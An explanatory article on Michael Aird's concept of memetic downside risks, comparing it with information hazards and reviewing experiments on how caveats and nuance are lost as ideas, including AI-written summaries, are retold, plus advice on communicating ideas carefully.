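# Memetic downside risks: how ideas can turn harmful as they spread

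## What a memetic downside risk is, and how it differs from an information hazard

A memetic downside risk is a risk of unintended harm from how an idea changes as people copy it, alter it and pass on some versions more than others. The original idea may be harmless or even good. For example, sound advice can lose its qualifications over a few dozen retellings and mislead the people it reaches.

The term comes from Michael Aird's *Memetic downside risks*, posted on 25 February 2020 on LessWrong, a discussion forum known for its writing on reasoning and on risks from artificial intelligence (AI). Aird based the post on an earlier one by Andrés Gómez Emilsson and Justin Shovelain. He wrote it for Convergence Analysis, a non-profit research organisation that works on reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

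### Memes, downsides and a map of effects

The word "memetic" goes back to Richard Dawkins, who introduced memes towards the end of *The Selfish Gene*. *What Happens If You Say "Meme"* repeats the usual definition, that memes are the units of selection in culture, as genes are in evolution. When people repeat a joke or an argument, their copies differ a little from what they heard, and some copies get repeated more than others. A population of ideas will therefore shift over time without anyone planning it.

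Some critics of memetics say its insights are common sense put in technical terms, and others say its claims are speculative and have little evidence. Aird grants in a footnote that both criticisms have some relevance to his own post, and he ends by asking others to find out how often ideas change in the ways he expects and how often the changes do harm. The basic definition assumes only that retellings differ and that some spread better than others. Aird's further claim that ideas tend to change in particular directions, such as towards simplicity, needs separate evidence.

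A "downside risk" is a possible bad effect of an action that is good overall, or that someone expected or intended to be good. (Investors use the phrase in a narrower sense.) A downside risk lowers the action's expected value, but the action may still be worth taking.

Aird had already made a map that sorts such effects by whether they are positive or negative and whether the person acting intended them. Whoever uses the map judges whether an effect is positive or negative, so deaths in a terrorist attack count as negative and intended, even though the attacker would call them a success. The other three examples below follow a student who decides to become an AI safety researcher.

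| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | Progress towards safe advanced AI | Deaths in a terrorist attack |
| **Unintended** | Interesting conversations with interesting people | Findings that also speed up work on unsafe AI |

Downside effects belong in the lower right cell, and a downside risk is the possibility of such an effect, considered before anyone has acted. Memetic downside risks are the downside risks in which the harm would come from the way an idea changed and spread. An effect can be unintended even if someone foresaw it. Someone might roll out a mass surveillance system knowing that it could lead to totalitarianism, but believing that it will do more good than harm. Aird would, with some hesitation, still call that outcome unintended. By the same reasoning, an author who expects newspapers to garble a paper and publishes it anyway is knowingly running a memetic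 downside risk.

Aird's post for Convergence Analysis uses "idea" broadly, to cover true and false statements, moral claims, concepts, and plans or methods, but not the behaviours and styles that "meme" often includes. Each way of stating or framing an idea counts as a separate variant. An idea can therefore evolve, in Aird's sense, without anyone rewording it, if one existing variant crowds out the others.

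### Earning to give

Aird's first example is earning to give, which means aiming to earn more so you can donate more. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours made the idea well known. The idea is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good, using evidence and argument.

In *Our mistakes*, a public list of the organisation's errors, 80,000 Hours staff wrote under 2014–15 that they had let themselves become too closely associated with earning to give. They noticed the problem in August 2014 at a conference of effective altruists in San Francisco. Many of the people there saw 80,000 Hours mainly as a promoter of earning to give, though they should have known the organisation better than anyone. The staff wrote that they had always considered it just one strategy among many, and that they now thought a minority of people should pursue it.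 As a result of the association, they wrote, "we've put off people who would have been interested in us otherwise".

The post for Convergence Analysis describes this history as evolution. As the idea spread, people simplified it or lost sight of the advice around it. The media preferred the simplified versions because they grabbed attention. Readers also remembered those versions more easily, so they were more likely to pass them on. Aird thinks the idea would have had few downsides if everyone had understood it as 80,000 Hours meant it.

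A 2015 article by 80,000 Hours complicates Aird's account. In it, the organisation said that only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term. The author had asked the team what share of altruistic graduates from good universities, open to any career, should aim to do so, and the four who replied said 10, 15, 15 and 20 percent. The author then explained why outsiders still had the wrong impression. Part of the explanation fits Aird's account well, because earning to give was simpler and more memorable than the rest of the advice, and it was controversial, so the media loved it. But the author also admitted that the organisation had led with the idea "very heavily as a marketing strategy", and that it used to believe that at least a large proportion of people should earn to give.

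According to a clarification added that July, the marketing amounted to staff often using earning to give to illustrate their advice and not pushing back when journalists wanted to focus on it. The author gives a 2012 magazine article as a typical example. It opens with the general idea of taking influential positions, then compares earning to give with charity work, and only briefly mentions politics and research.

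Part of what Aird treats as distortion was fairly accurate. Someone who thought in 2014 that 80,000 Hours was mainly about earning to give may just have absorbed the emphasis of its publicity, or remembered a view that its staff had since given up. The staff had changed their minds because effective altruist organisations were reporting that they lacked talent more than money, and because very large donors had appeared. Their statement that they had always seen earning to give as one strategy among many is compatible with their 2015 admission, since an organisation can recommend several strategies and still think that one of them suits a large proportion of people. But the statement leaves out that they had once recommended earning to give to a larger share of people, and Aird quotes it without the admission.

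This leaves selection as the memetic part of the explanation. Journalists and readers kept one of the several messages the organisation was sending. The 2015 article's author regrets not having seen "how sticky an idea it would be" and not having known that someone would have to steer the press away from it. Aird's definition covers this selection, because a shift in which variants prevail is enough. It is unclear how much of the harm selection explains, because 80,000 Hours gives no figure for the people it put off, and there is no way to separate those who met a garbled version from those who met the organisation's own early pitch and disliked it.

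A better example than earning to give is the similar problem that 80,000 Hours had with AI by early 2020. In an informal poll, several highly engaged members of the effective altruism community overestimated by a factor of two to five how highly its staff valued careers in AI relative to its other long-term priorities. The staff decided against correcting this impression with a blog post saying that most effective altruists should not work on AI, because a similar post about earning to give had "created a much stronger meme than we intended".

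That post was almost certainly the 2015 article, which is full of qualifications. It recommends well-paid jobs as a way to start a career. It says that the right share is probably above 10 percent for someone who puts global poverty first and thinks highly of cash transfers, and that far too few altruistic people outside effective altruism consider earning to give at all. If readers came away believing that 80,000 Hours had turned against earning to give, the message changed on its way to them, and this time the organisation had not been advertising the changed version. The evidence is still thin, since it is only one sentence by an organisation about its own audience.

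### Information hazards

Most discussion of dangerous ideas uses the term "information hazard". Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines this as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the prospect of its spreading, where the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False information can also do harm, but Bostrom sets it aside, saying that many of the ways it does so are obvious.

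Bostrom then sorts the hazards into types, starting with the form in which the information spreads. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, a capable developer may need only the idea that fission could power a bomb. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. There are so many ways to do harm that an attacker would have to search for a long time to find the best one, and public debate about defence against viruses shortens the search by suggesting that viruses are a promising option. Bostrom concludes that discussing an idea can do further damage even after it has been published. Trying to suppress an idea can also draw attention to it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret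 Thatcher tried to ban it.

According to the post for Convergence Analysis, neither an information hazard nor a memetic downside risk is a special case of the other. Suppose someone gives a pathogen's genetic sequence to a single reader who means to use it, and the reader tells nobody and gets every letter right. The sequence is just as dangerous even though it hasn't evolved, so this is only an information hazard. The two also differ in intention. A memetic downside risk is unintended by definition, but a weapon design is still an information hazard if someone publishes it so that an army can use it.

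Some cases are both memetic downside risks and information hazards, although they are harder to find than Aird's discussion suggests. A true idea that becomes harmful by changing has to remain true, because harm from a false idea doesn't clearly fit Bostrom's definition of an information hazard. The post gives research methods as one example. Scientists keep refining them, and the more useful versions replace the others, which may speed up progress on dangerous technologies as well as beneficial ones. Bostrom's attention hazard suggests another example. If a biosecurity report describes twenty threats and newspapers repeat only the most frightening, the coverage is still accurate, but an attacker can use it to decide where to start.

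Aird says that memetic downside risks overlap substantially with unintended information hazards, but this seems to overstate the overlap. Bostrom limits his inquiry into information hazards to the ways in which true information can be harmful, and the changes that worry Aird most, lost caveats and exaggerations, usually turn a true statement into a false one. The overlap would be large if spreading a true claim counted as an information hazard whenever other people were likely to garble it, but that looser reading fits Bostrom's inquiry less well.

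The post gives alternative medicine as an example of a memetic downside risk that cannot be an information hazard, because its claims are false. These claims often seem simpler and more impressive than those of mainstream medicine, which may help them survive without evidence. They do harm through side effects and cost, and by drawing patients away from treatments that work.

This example probably does not meet Aird's own definition. A downside risk is a risk of an action that was good, or that somebody expected or intended to be good, and he names no action or actor here. One could imagine a well-meaning healer who recommends a herb, but if the herb never worked, the advice was bad from the start and retelling only spread it to more patients. A proper case would start with a sound or modest claim, such as that the herb slightly eases a fever, and retelling would turn it into a claim that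 the herb cures cancer. The post traces no such history for any remedy. Earning to give is a better example. It is a strategy rather than a true statement, 80,000 Hours promoted it in good faith, and the false belief that the organisation cared about little else put people off.

Bostrom's catalogue contains one entry close to Aird's concern, the evocation hazard. This is the risk that a particular way of presenting something will set off undesirable states of mind, as a vivid description can where dry prose would not. Like a memetic downside risk, it depends on the version of an idea rather than its bare content. The entry covers how a vivid version affects the people who encounter it. Aird took up the further question of how that version becomes the one everybody encounters.

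### The dispute over the name

The post nearly had another title. In early 2020, while Aird was reworking the older post, which had used the phrase "meme hazards", another LessWrong writer proposed "memetic hazard" as a name for knowledge that harms the person who has it. Some people were using "information hazard" in this narrow sense, but in a summary of Bostrom for Convergence Analysis, Aird insists that such knowledge is only a subset of information hazards. The subset includes spoilers, which harm the person who hears them, but not bomb blueprints, which mostly threaten other people.

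Aird commented that the proposed name, "memetic hazard", was misleading. Memes include ideas of every kind, not only true information, so the term should cover more than "information hazard" does. Convergence Analysis had been hoping to use it for that broader concept that same week. The writer immediately switched to "cognitohazard", a word from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction project.

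A critic who had worked on information hazards then objected to Aird's plan. The critic argued that "memetic hazard" already had an established, narrow meaning, since people kept asking how such hazards related to information hazards. Giving nearly the same name to a different concept would leave everyone explaining the difference for years, as people now have to explain that the Council of Europe, the Council of the European Union and the European Council are separate bodies. The critic also doubted that the broader concept was worth naming. If it only added falsehoods to information hazards, it added very little, because most people already agree that falsehoods are bad and know what harm they do.

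Aird conceded much of this. He had not realised how widely people used the term, and he agreed that a label for true or false information that causes harm had little value. He wanted to capture mutation and selection, through which catchier and simpler versions of an idea come to dominate. He had considered "idea mutation hazard", which left out selection, and "idea selection hazard", which left out mutation. The critic suggested "communication hazard". The name Aird published avoids the clash but is less catchy.

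Aird's reply holds for his published definition, which depends only on how the harm comes about, whether or not the idea is true. It holds less well for alternative medicine, where most of the harm comes from the ideas being false and it is conjecture that they evolved. For that example, there is no very good answer to the critic's question of what the new category adds to the familiar point that false beliefs are dangerous.

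The terminology remained unsettled afterwards. In *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info*, the author chose "exfohazard" as the term for such information. In the discussion, the person who had proposed "cognitohazard" said that it had not caught on.

The term "memetic downside risk" has also attracted little attention, and the post drew few comments. One commenter gives the example of Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which people satisfy basic needs before higher ones. The commenter had once criticised the scheme for overlooking exceptions, but then read Maslow's paper and found caveats that the popular version had dropped. Maslow had called the scheme somewhat speculative, said it needed testing, and allowed for cases where people pursue higher needs first.

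In 2021 Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, published a reading list on information hazards, with summaries that Corey Wood prepared during a summer internship. The list has long notes on how to judge whether information is dangerous and what to do with it, but it gives little beyond the definition for Aird's post.

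## How ideas change as they spread, and what experiments show

Aird expects ideas to evolve towards simplicity, salience, usefulness and perceived usefulness. He treats each as a selection pressure, something that makes people more likely to notice, remember or pass on certain versions of an idea. Ideas also change by chance.

### The directions and how they could do harm

Simple versions of an idea are easier to understand, remember and repeat than complicated ones, so they may come to dominate. The post for Convergence Analysis illustrates this with earning to give and hedge drift, Stefan Schubert's term for the gradual loss of a claim's caveats as others repeat it. The harm comes from what the simple version leaves out. For example, someone may follow advice that its author meant only for a few people in unusual circumstances.

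Aird thinks ideas are more salient, meaning they stand out more, when they cause strong emotions, especially negative ones. In his hypothetical example, newspapers turn an AI researcher's careful warning into a prediction of extinction, and work on AI safety loses respect as a result.

Useful ideas spread because people have good reason to adopt them. In a post for Convergence Analysis, Aird writes that this is beneficial in the vast majority of cases, except when the people who become more capable are malicious, misinformed or careless. The harm in those cases doesn't depend on the idea being distorted. Refined research methods, for example, can speed up dangerous work even if everyone copies them exactly, so preserving the caveats would not help.

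The post also considers usefulness for social signalling. If people hold political beliefs partly to show loyalty to their group, more extreme beliefs may spread because they show that loyalty better. The believer gains socially, but everyone has to live with the resulting policies.

People often cannot tell how useful an idea is, which gives an advantage to ideas whose usefulness is exaggerated. Suppose a scientist runs an exploratory study of a cancer treatment on an unrepresentative sample. Journalists and patients may prefer the version in which the treatment definitely works, and money may then go to that treatment instead of to better candidates. This advantage should shrink where people can easily check whether something works.

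Ideas can change by chance in two ways. One is noise, the random copying errors that nobody corrects, as in the children's game of telephone. The other is memetic drift, where luck affects which existing variants survive, as in genetic drift. There are usually more ways to make an idea worse than better, so Aird expects both to be harmful on the whole, though typically only slightly.

He built on a post by Shovelain and Gómez Emilsson, *Why Care About Meme Hazards and Thoughts on How to Handle Them*, which gave a longer list of eight tendencies. Most of them reappear in his 2020 work under other headings.

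| Earlier post | 2020 post |
|---|---|
| Noise from imperfect copying | Noise |
| Simplicity | Simplicity |
| Ease of memorising and communicating | Part of simplicity and salience |
| Saliency | Salience |
| Usefulness | Usefulness |
| Uses for social signalling | A form of usefulness |
| Overselling | Perceived usefulness |
| Inciting arms races | Absent |
| Absent | Memetic drift |

An arms race starts when an idea gives someone an edge in a zero-sum game. Shovelain and Gómez Emilsson argue that if one agency discovers a new marketing method, the others have to pay for research to match it. They add that ideas evolve quickly in arms races because competitors keep producing new versions. The method's usefulness explains why each agency adopts it, but not why all of them may end up worse off, having spent the money without gaining a lasting advantage. The 2020 list is less complete because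 it omits arms races.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers helps to separate how much of an idea's change comes from mutation and how much from selection. Suppose that each person who holds the careful version retells it once, and that 10 percent of these retellings lose the caveat. Each person who holds the bare version retells it 1.2 times, and nobody restores the caveat. If one round produces *C* careful and *B* bare retellings, the next will on average produce 0.9*C* careful and 1.2*B* + 0.1*C* bare ones.

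If one person starts with the careful version and we count only the newest retellings, the tenth round has an average of 0.35 careful retellings and 1.95 bare ones, so the bare version makes up about 85 percent of the total. The table also shows the results when the bare version has no advantage and when fewer caveats are lost.

| Retellings that lose the caveat | Retellings per bare holder | Bare share after 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
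|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 85% | 99% |
| 10% | 1 | 65% | 88% |
| 2% | 1.2 | 37% | 84% |

In the middle row, the bare version becomes the most common even though nobody prefers it. That most people know a crude version of an idea is therefore poor evidence that crude versions spread better. In the bottom row, careful copying delays the change, but the bare version eventually takes over because it spreads slightly better.

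Experiments differ in whether they can detect mutation or selection. In a transmission chain, each participant retells what the previous one passed on. These chains are good for studying mutation, but the variants never compete, because participants have to pass on whatever they received. An experiment can detect selection only if people can choose what to repeat.

### Shorter messages and lost caveats

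Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, ran 15 chains of conversations and analysed up to ten people in each. The first person spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, and then discussed it freely with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The researchers identified 61 units of information in the conversations and tracked each one along the chains. In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 units. Thirteen reached the second position, and three reached the last in distorted form. Participants also introduced seven new units, two of which survived to the end.

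As the messages shrank, the chains grew further apart rather than converging on a shared simple core. Between pairs of chains, an average of 53 percent of the units in one chain's first message were missing from the other's, and by the tenth position this had risen to 87 percent. One chain ended up focused on Greenpeace protests and another on breast-feeding. Side effects, personal anecdotes and other kinds of information all disappeared at similar rates. These results look more like noise than a pull towards simplicity.

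Facebook once offered a better test of selection, because its users chose what to copy. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) traced 4,087 memes, with more than 460 million copies in total, from a period when the site had no "share" button for text. People copied posts by hand and sometimes edited them. For a meme that began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care", 11 percent of copies introduced a change.

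Slightly shorter variants of a meme did a little better than longer ones, but very short variants did worse, perhaps because they had lost part of the message. Four-word sequences from the middle of a meme's most popular variant appeared in 70 percent of its other variants, compared with 50 percent for sequences at the very end. A caveat in the last line would therefore have been the most likely to be lost, although this pattern may only reflect how people select text with a mouse.

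Language models do not reliably shorten what they retell. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 steps, using six now-old models. Texts got shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 model, but longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral. Texts changed less when the models were told to rephrase them without altering the meaning than when they were told to continue them or take inspiration from them.

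The evidence is stronger for the loss of qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three kinds of broadening: dropping a restriction on who a result applied to, moving a finding from the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation. The odds of such broad conclusions were about twice as high in summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. For full medical articles, the odds were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries that experts had written for other doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect, so people can summarise without this bias, at least when they know the subject and write for specialists.

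The measure is strict enough to count a change from "did not" to "does not" in a sentence about coffee and heartbeats, which many readers would think harmless. Results varied widely by model. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, while Llama 3.3 added a broad conclusion in up to 73 percent of cases. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

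In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI systems passed information along for 100 iterations. Places, organisations and central figures tended to survive, but hedges and quotations quickly disappeared, so tentative claims came out sounding certain. Asking the last system to write for a human reader raised the average number of surviving elements only from 8.7 to 8.8. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), five models repeatedly rewrote text. For four of them, changes towards less certainty stayed below 15 percent, however long the chain became.

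It is less clear how to prevent hedge drift. Peters and Chin-Yee found that removing most of the randomness from a model's choice of words cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, making the model always pick the most likely next word increased the distortion of certainty by 9 to 20 percent. These are different outcomes, since a claim can become broader without becoming more certain, but the results suggest that a setting that reduces one kind of hedge drift may worsen another.

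### Alarming messages

In the triclosan chains, negative statements outlasted positive ones. Based on the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data, about 24 percent of the negative statements remained at the tenth position, against 11 percent of the positive ones. This seems to support Aird's expectation about negative emotions, but the researchers instead attribute it to speakers changing the message to fit their own opinions. People who thought triclosan dangerous tended to drop the reassuring parts, and people who were less worried tended to do the opposite, although the correlation was modest, at 0.25.

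Participants were already fairly worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics, averaging about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. A more relaxed group might well have made the message more reassuring. In the team's simulations, small initial biases grew over repeated retellings, even when the original message was neutral or contradicted them. After 50 retellings, the message was usually either strongly alarming or strongly reassuring. Stress can weaken this amplification, according to *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*.

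Other experiments show more directly that people don't always favour bad news. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, players could send their neighbours signals of danger or safety before a possible disaster. Safety signals spread faster than danger signals, and false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* describes a related experiment with several rounds. When a disaster was coming, false safety signals spread further than true warnings in the first round, but the warnings spread further in later rounds. The signals in these games weren't vivid in the way a frightening headline is, so the results leave open whether vivid wording helps a warning spread.

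### Useful ideas and oversold ones

Few would dispute that people improve useful ideas as they pass them on. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) cites laboratory studies that reproduced this accumulation of improvements, called a "ratchet", over generations of participants. These studies support the first half of Aird's claim about usefulness. Whether the improvements raise risk depends on what people use them for, which a laboratory task cannot show.

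Hébert-Dufresne, Lovato and colleagues (2024), in *Self-reinforcing cascades*, modelled how improvement affects spread. An idea starts with a quality of 1. Each time it reaches a new person it gains one unit with probability *p* or loses one with probability 1 − *p*. A branch dies when its quality falls to zero or when the holder has nobody left to tell. If each person has ℓ contacts on average, the idea can spread without limit once *p* exceeds

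½ (1 − √(1 − 1/ℓ²)).

With three contacts, the threshold is about 2.9 percent, compared with one third in a standard model, where a single failure ends a branch. The threshold is much lower because a branch that improves early can survive later setbacks. However, "quality" in the team's model means only whatever keeps an idea spreading, and the team proposes the model for rumours and conspiracy theories as well as software. The model therefore cannot distinguish useful ideas from oversold ones, and the team did not measure how the quality of any real idea changed.

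Facebook data provide some evidence on social signalling. Adamic and colleagues found that variants containing "paste if you agree" had 2.84 times as many copies on average as variants of the same memes without it. Political groups also preferred variants that suited them. On a scale from −2 (very liberal) to 2 (very conservative), people who shared the health care version averaged −0.87, while those who shared a version complaining about taxes and government spending averaged 0.97. Variants clearly adapted to groups, but the data do not show them becoming more extreme over time, which Aird's polarisation example would require.

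In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases on health research from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles they described and the 668 news stories that resulted. They called a statement exaggerated if it went beyond the article, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause. Between 33 and 40 percent of the releases exaggerated, depending on the kind of statement. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81 percent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 percent when it did not. Much of the distortion was therefore already in the press releases. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found that exaggeration in releases and in news was still strongly linked in 2014 and 2015.

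Exaggerated press releases got slightly more coverage, as would be expected if overselling helps a claim spread, but the differences were not statistically significant. Among releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57 percent led to at least one news story, compared with 50 percent of the others. The gaps for health advice and for animal research were about as large.

*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) then studied 534 press releases from leading journals. Releases with exaggerated advice were covered less often than those with other advice (34 against 53 percent). Releases with exaggerated causal claims were covered more often than those with other causal claims (66 against 49 percent), though that difference could be due to chance. Caveats did not reduce coverage in either this set of releases or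 the earlier one. The odds that a news story included a caveat were more than nine times as high when the release had one.

These findings are evidence against a large advantage for exaggeration, but they don't rule out a small one. Coverage of 57 percent against 50 percent is a ratio of 1.13, and the 2014 study was too small to distinguish that from no advantage. As the worked example shows, an advantage of that size would matter a great deal if it recurred at every retelling. But the 2016 result for advice went the other way, so exaggeration does not seem to help in general. The comparisons are also observational, so more exciting research may have attracted both exaggeration and journalists.

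### Luck

The best evidence for memetic drift comes from the same Facebook data. Adamic and colleagues compared the data with the Yule process, a model in which every existing copy is equally likely to be copied next and a fixed share of new copies contain a change. No variant's content gives it an advantage, but popularity becomes very unequal because a variant with many copies is more likely to gain another. When changes are rare, the model predicts that a fraction 1/(*y*(*y* + 1)) of variants will have exactly *y* copies. Half of the variants would have only one copy, while a few would have enormous numbers.

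This is a power law with an exponent of 2, and the exponents for the largest memes averaged 2.01. The researchers concluded that most changes were neutral and that only some gave a variant an advantage. A variant may therefore be dominant because it had an early lead.

They studied one kind of text on one site. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) points out that people can now share a post exactly instead of copying and pasting it. Exact sharing prevents copying errors, but users can still choose between variants, and one variant can still spread more than the others by chance.

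Errors can also build up when AI systems pass work from one to the next. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) cites research in which accuracy collapsed within five stages.

### Is memetics only common sense?

Critics who call memetics common sense are right about some of these findings. Anyone could predict, without a theory of memes, that people will forget most of what they read about triclosan. But the studies of press releases and AI summaries give little support to the common-sense beliefs that exaggeration wins coverage and that asking for accuracy produces it.

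The other criticism, that memetics is untested, is weaker now than when Aird partly conceded it in 2020, and researchers had already tested some of its claims by then. There is now good evidence that AI systems drop caveats when they retell ideas, but only weak evidence of a preference for brevity. Any advantage that alarming ideas have depends heavily on the audience and the setting.

The harder question for Aird is whether selection is the main cause of these changes. Perez and colleagues draw on cultural attraction theory, which holds that ideas settle into stable forms because of how people transform them when passing them on. They measured a property of each text, such as its length or difficulty, at the start and end of a chain and fitted a line, final = *a* + *s* × initial. If *s* lies between −1 and 1, repeating the chain moves the property toward *a*/(1 − *s*), whatever its initial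 value. Every combination of model, task and property had such an end point, even though the texts did not compete. The triclosan conversations also fit this theory, since speakers kept changing the message to suit what they already believed.

Aird's definition covers this because it includes mutation. But his four directions are selection pressures, and much of the best evidence for lost caveats comes from experiments without selection. A careful idea can therefore lose its caveats even if its audience doesn't prefer crude ideas.

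### From change to harm

A changed message does harm only if someone believes or acts on it and is worse off as a result. The triclosan study measured belief, but not action or harm. Moussaïd and colleagues found that listeners moved towards the view in the message they heard, and tended to move more when it was further from their earlier view (a correlation of 0.55). But the risks of triclosan were disputed, so it was impossible to tell whether a listener who became more worried had been misled.

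*Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*, an experiment on AI health advice, found that people perceived substantially more risk when media framing stressed the risks. The experimenters set the framing themselves, so the result shows that framing can affect perceived risk, but not that retelling would produce such framing. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written content can also change what people decide to buy. A changed decision is closer to harm than a changed belief, but the new decision may be better than the old one.

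Ideas that change as they spread could most plausibly do serious damage in medicine. One trial found that specified weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for them. Peters and Chin-Yee warn that such summaries could lead doctors to use unsafe treatments, but they did not test the effect on doctors. Sumner and colleagues say that the damage from misleading health news is hard to predict or prove because so many things influence how audiences respond. None of these studies follows a sound idea through its retellings to an injury or a bad policy, so how often memetic harm occurs remains unknown.

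## The advice on framing and spreading ideas, and the objections to it

Since nobody knows how often memetic harm occurs, nobody can calculate how much caution it deserves. The post for Convergence Analysis suggests starting from existing advice: the organisation's rule for information hazards, a model of which channels preserve an idea's nuance, and Stefan Schubert's suggestions for keeping caveats attached to claims. An author who follows the advice usually reaches fewer readers, and most of the objections are about this loss.

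### Potency and rarity

Aird published a post on information hazards, also for Convergence Analysis, two days before the one on memetic downside risks. He argues that constant worry about such hazards would be paralysing, so people need a quick way to tell when a closer look is worthwhile. They should first ask how potent the information is, meaning how much difference it could make, and then how counterfactually rare it is, meaning how few other people have it or soon will. They need to think carefully about the dangers and choose a response only if the information is both potent and rare.

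Aird applies the rule to ideas in general, saying that careful thought is typically worthwhile when an idea could have a large impact and nothing like it is already well known. Another reason he gives for thinking before publication is that ideas persist. People often keep reasoning from a claim after it is retracted, even when they remember the retraction well.

Sometimes the right response is to share the idea anyway. The alternatives affect retelling in different ways:

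- **Dry framing** removes the drama that makes a crude version stand out. It may cost little. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, analysed more than 2 million tweets about research. Tweets one standard deviation higher in negative emotional language got only 0.3 percent more retweets, and those higher in moral-emotional language got 1.6 percent more.
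- **Sharing only a part** works when the author can cut out the dangerous part, such as a laboratory method. It can backfire with memetic risks, because an author who publishes a result without its conditions has done the damage that retelling would have done.
- **Sharing with chosen people** means fewer and better-informed retellers, for as long as they keep the idea to themselves.
- **Withholding** the idea gives up all of its benefits. If other people are about to publish the same thing, it also lets them choose the wording.

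Rarity is harder to judge for memetic risks than for a pathogen's genetic sequence. The 2015 article by 80,000 Hours, for example, was about earning to give, a familiar topic, but many readers did not know the organisation's view of it. Since people can garble a new message on an old topic, it makes more sense to ask whether the message is new than whether the topic is.

The rule also has no threshold for potency or rarity, so an anxious author could consider almost any idea potent. Aird acknowledges in a footnote that some people may already be cautious enough, or too cautious, so he recommends moving towards an appropriate level of caution, not always towards more.

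### The fidelity model

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs conferences and an online forum for the effective altruism community and supports its local groups. In 2017 Kerry Vaughan described the model the Centre was using to decide how to spread its ideas. Vaughan judged a channel's fidelity by its breadth (how many ideas it has room for), depth (how much nuance it allows), environment (whether people there are open to changing their minds) and feedback (whether speakers can adjust the message as they go).

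A heated political argument on Twitter does badly on all four, while a long personal conversation or a conference lasting several days does well. Vaughan thought clever framing could solve only part of the problem, because some channels force a speaker to simplify an idea.

The case for caution also relies on Owen Cotton-Barratt's model of how much people know about an idea and how favourably they see it. Publicity that makes people aware of an idea without making them like it can win some supporters now but reduce the number who will ever join. For example, a crude newspaper article might put off readers who would have liked the full version of the idea. This assumes that many people would respond well if they understood the idea properly.

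The Centre therefore moved away from the mass media and towards books, podcasts, academic work and in-person meetings. Aird recommends the same principles, but adds that there may still be other reasons to use a low-fidelity channel, such as the difficulty of getting published in academic journals.

Vaughan's four criteria describe how well the first audience understands an idea more than what that audience passes on. In the triclosan experiment, people talked face to face, yet the first retelling typically lost more than half the content. Those conversations may have been less thorough than the ones Vaughan had in mind. Still, even a long conversation has to be retold from memory, unlike an essay, which a reader can forward unchanged.

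The model also leaves out how much harm a misunderstanding does. Suppose a channel reaches *N* people and a fraction *f* of them understand the idea. If each of these does an amount of good *b*, and each person who misunderstands does an amount of harm *h*, the net effect is

*N*(*fb* − (1 − *f*)*h*).

This is positive whenever *h*/*b* is less than *f*/(1 − *f*). If only 20 percent of the audience understands the idea, the channel still does more good than harm as long as the harm from each misunderstanding is less than a quarter of the benefit from each correct understanding. The mass media would therefore be worth using, despite their low fidelity, for an idea that does little enough harm when misunderstood.

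A later comment, apparently by Vaughan, concedes this point. It replies to someone who argued that a new organisation promoting effective giving, meaning donations to the charities that do the most good, could gain even from slightly inaccurate coverage. The comment says that the original article had not discussed risk assessment and that some misunderstandings do less harm than others. Effective giving seemed low-risk to the commenter because it was close to what people already believed and earlier attempts to spread it had caused no particular problems. The commenter asked for counterexamples, and another reader could think of only one, which came from a personal exchange, not from the media, and had probably affected a single person's donations.

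Another objection came from a campaigner with long experience of political social media, who accepted the fidelity model but not the conclusion that effective altruist organisations should stay off social media. The campaigner argued that people there will discuss the ideas anyway, working from second-hand accounts, and that newcomers will form their impressions from those accounts. In terms of the formula, the alternative to posting is not zero, because inaccurate versions will reach people either way.

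Another writer, who had worked on product growth in technology companies, doubted that official accounts would help. Platforms reward the most extreme version of an idea, so posting may supply more material to distort, and researchers can lose hours correcting hostile readings. That is a good reason to leave the accounts to dedicated communicators, but it doesn't address the campaigner's point that silence has downsides too.

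The Centre for Effective Altruism has since moved towards the campaigner's position. In 2023 its head of communications still wanted to avoid mass attention, partly because articles might dwell on FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed the year before and had close ties to the movement. The Centre planned to explain effective altruism on its own channels instead. By 2025, in its *Stewardship* strategy, the Centre admitted that "we've let critics define us" and promised more work on media relations and marketing for a wider audience.

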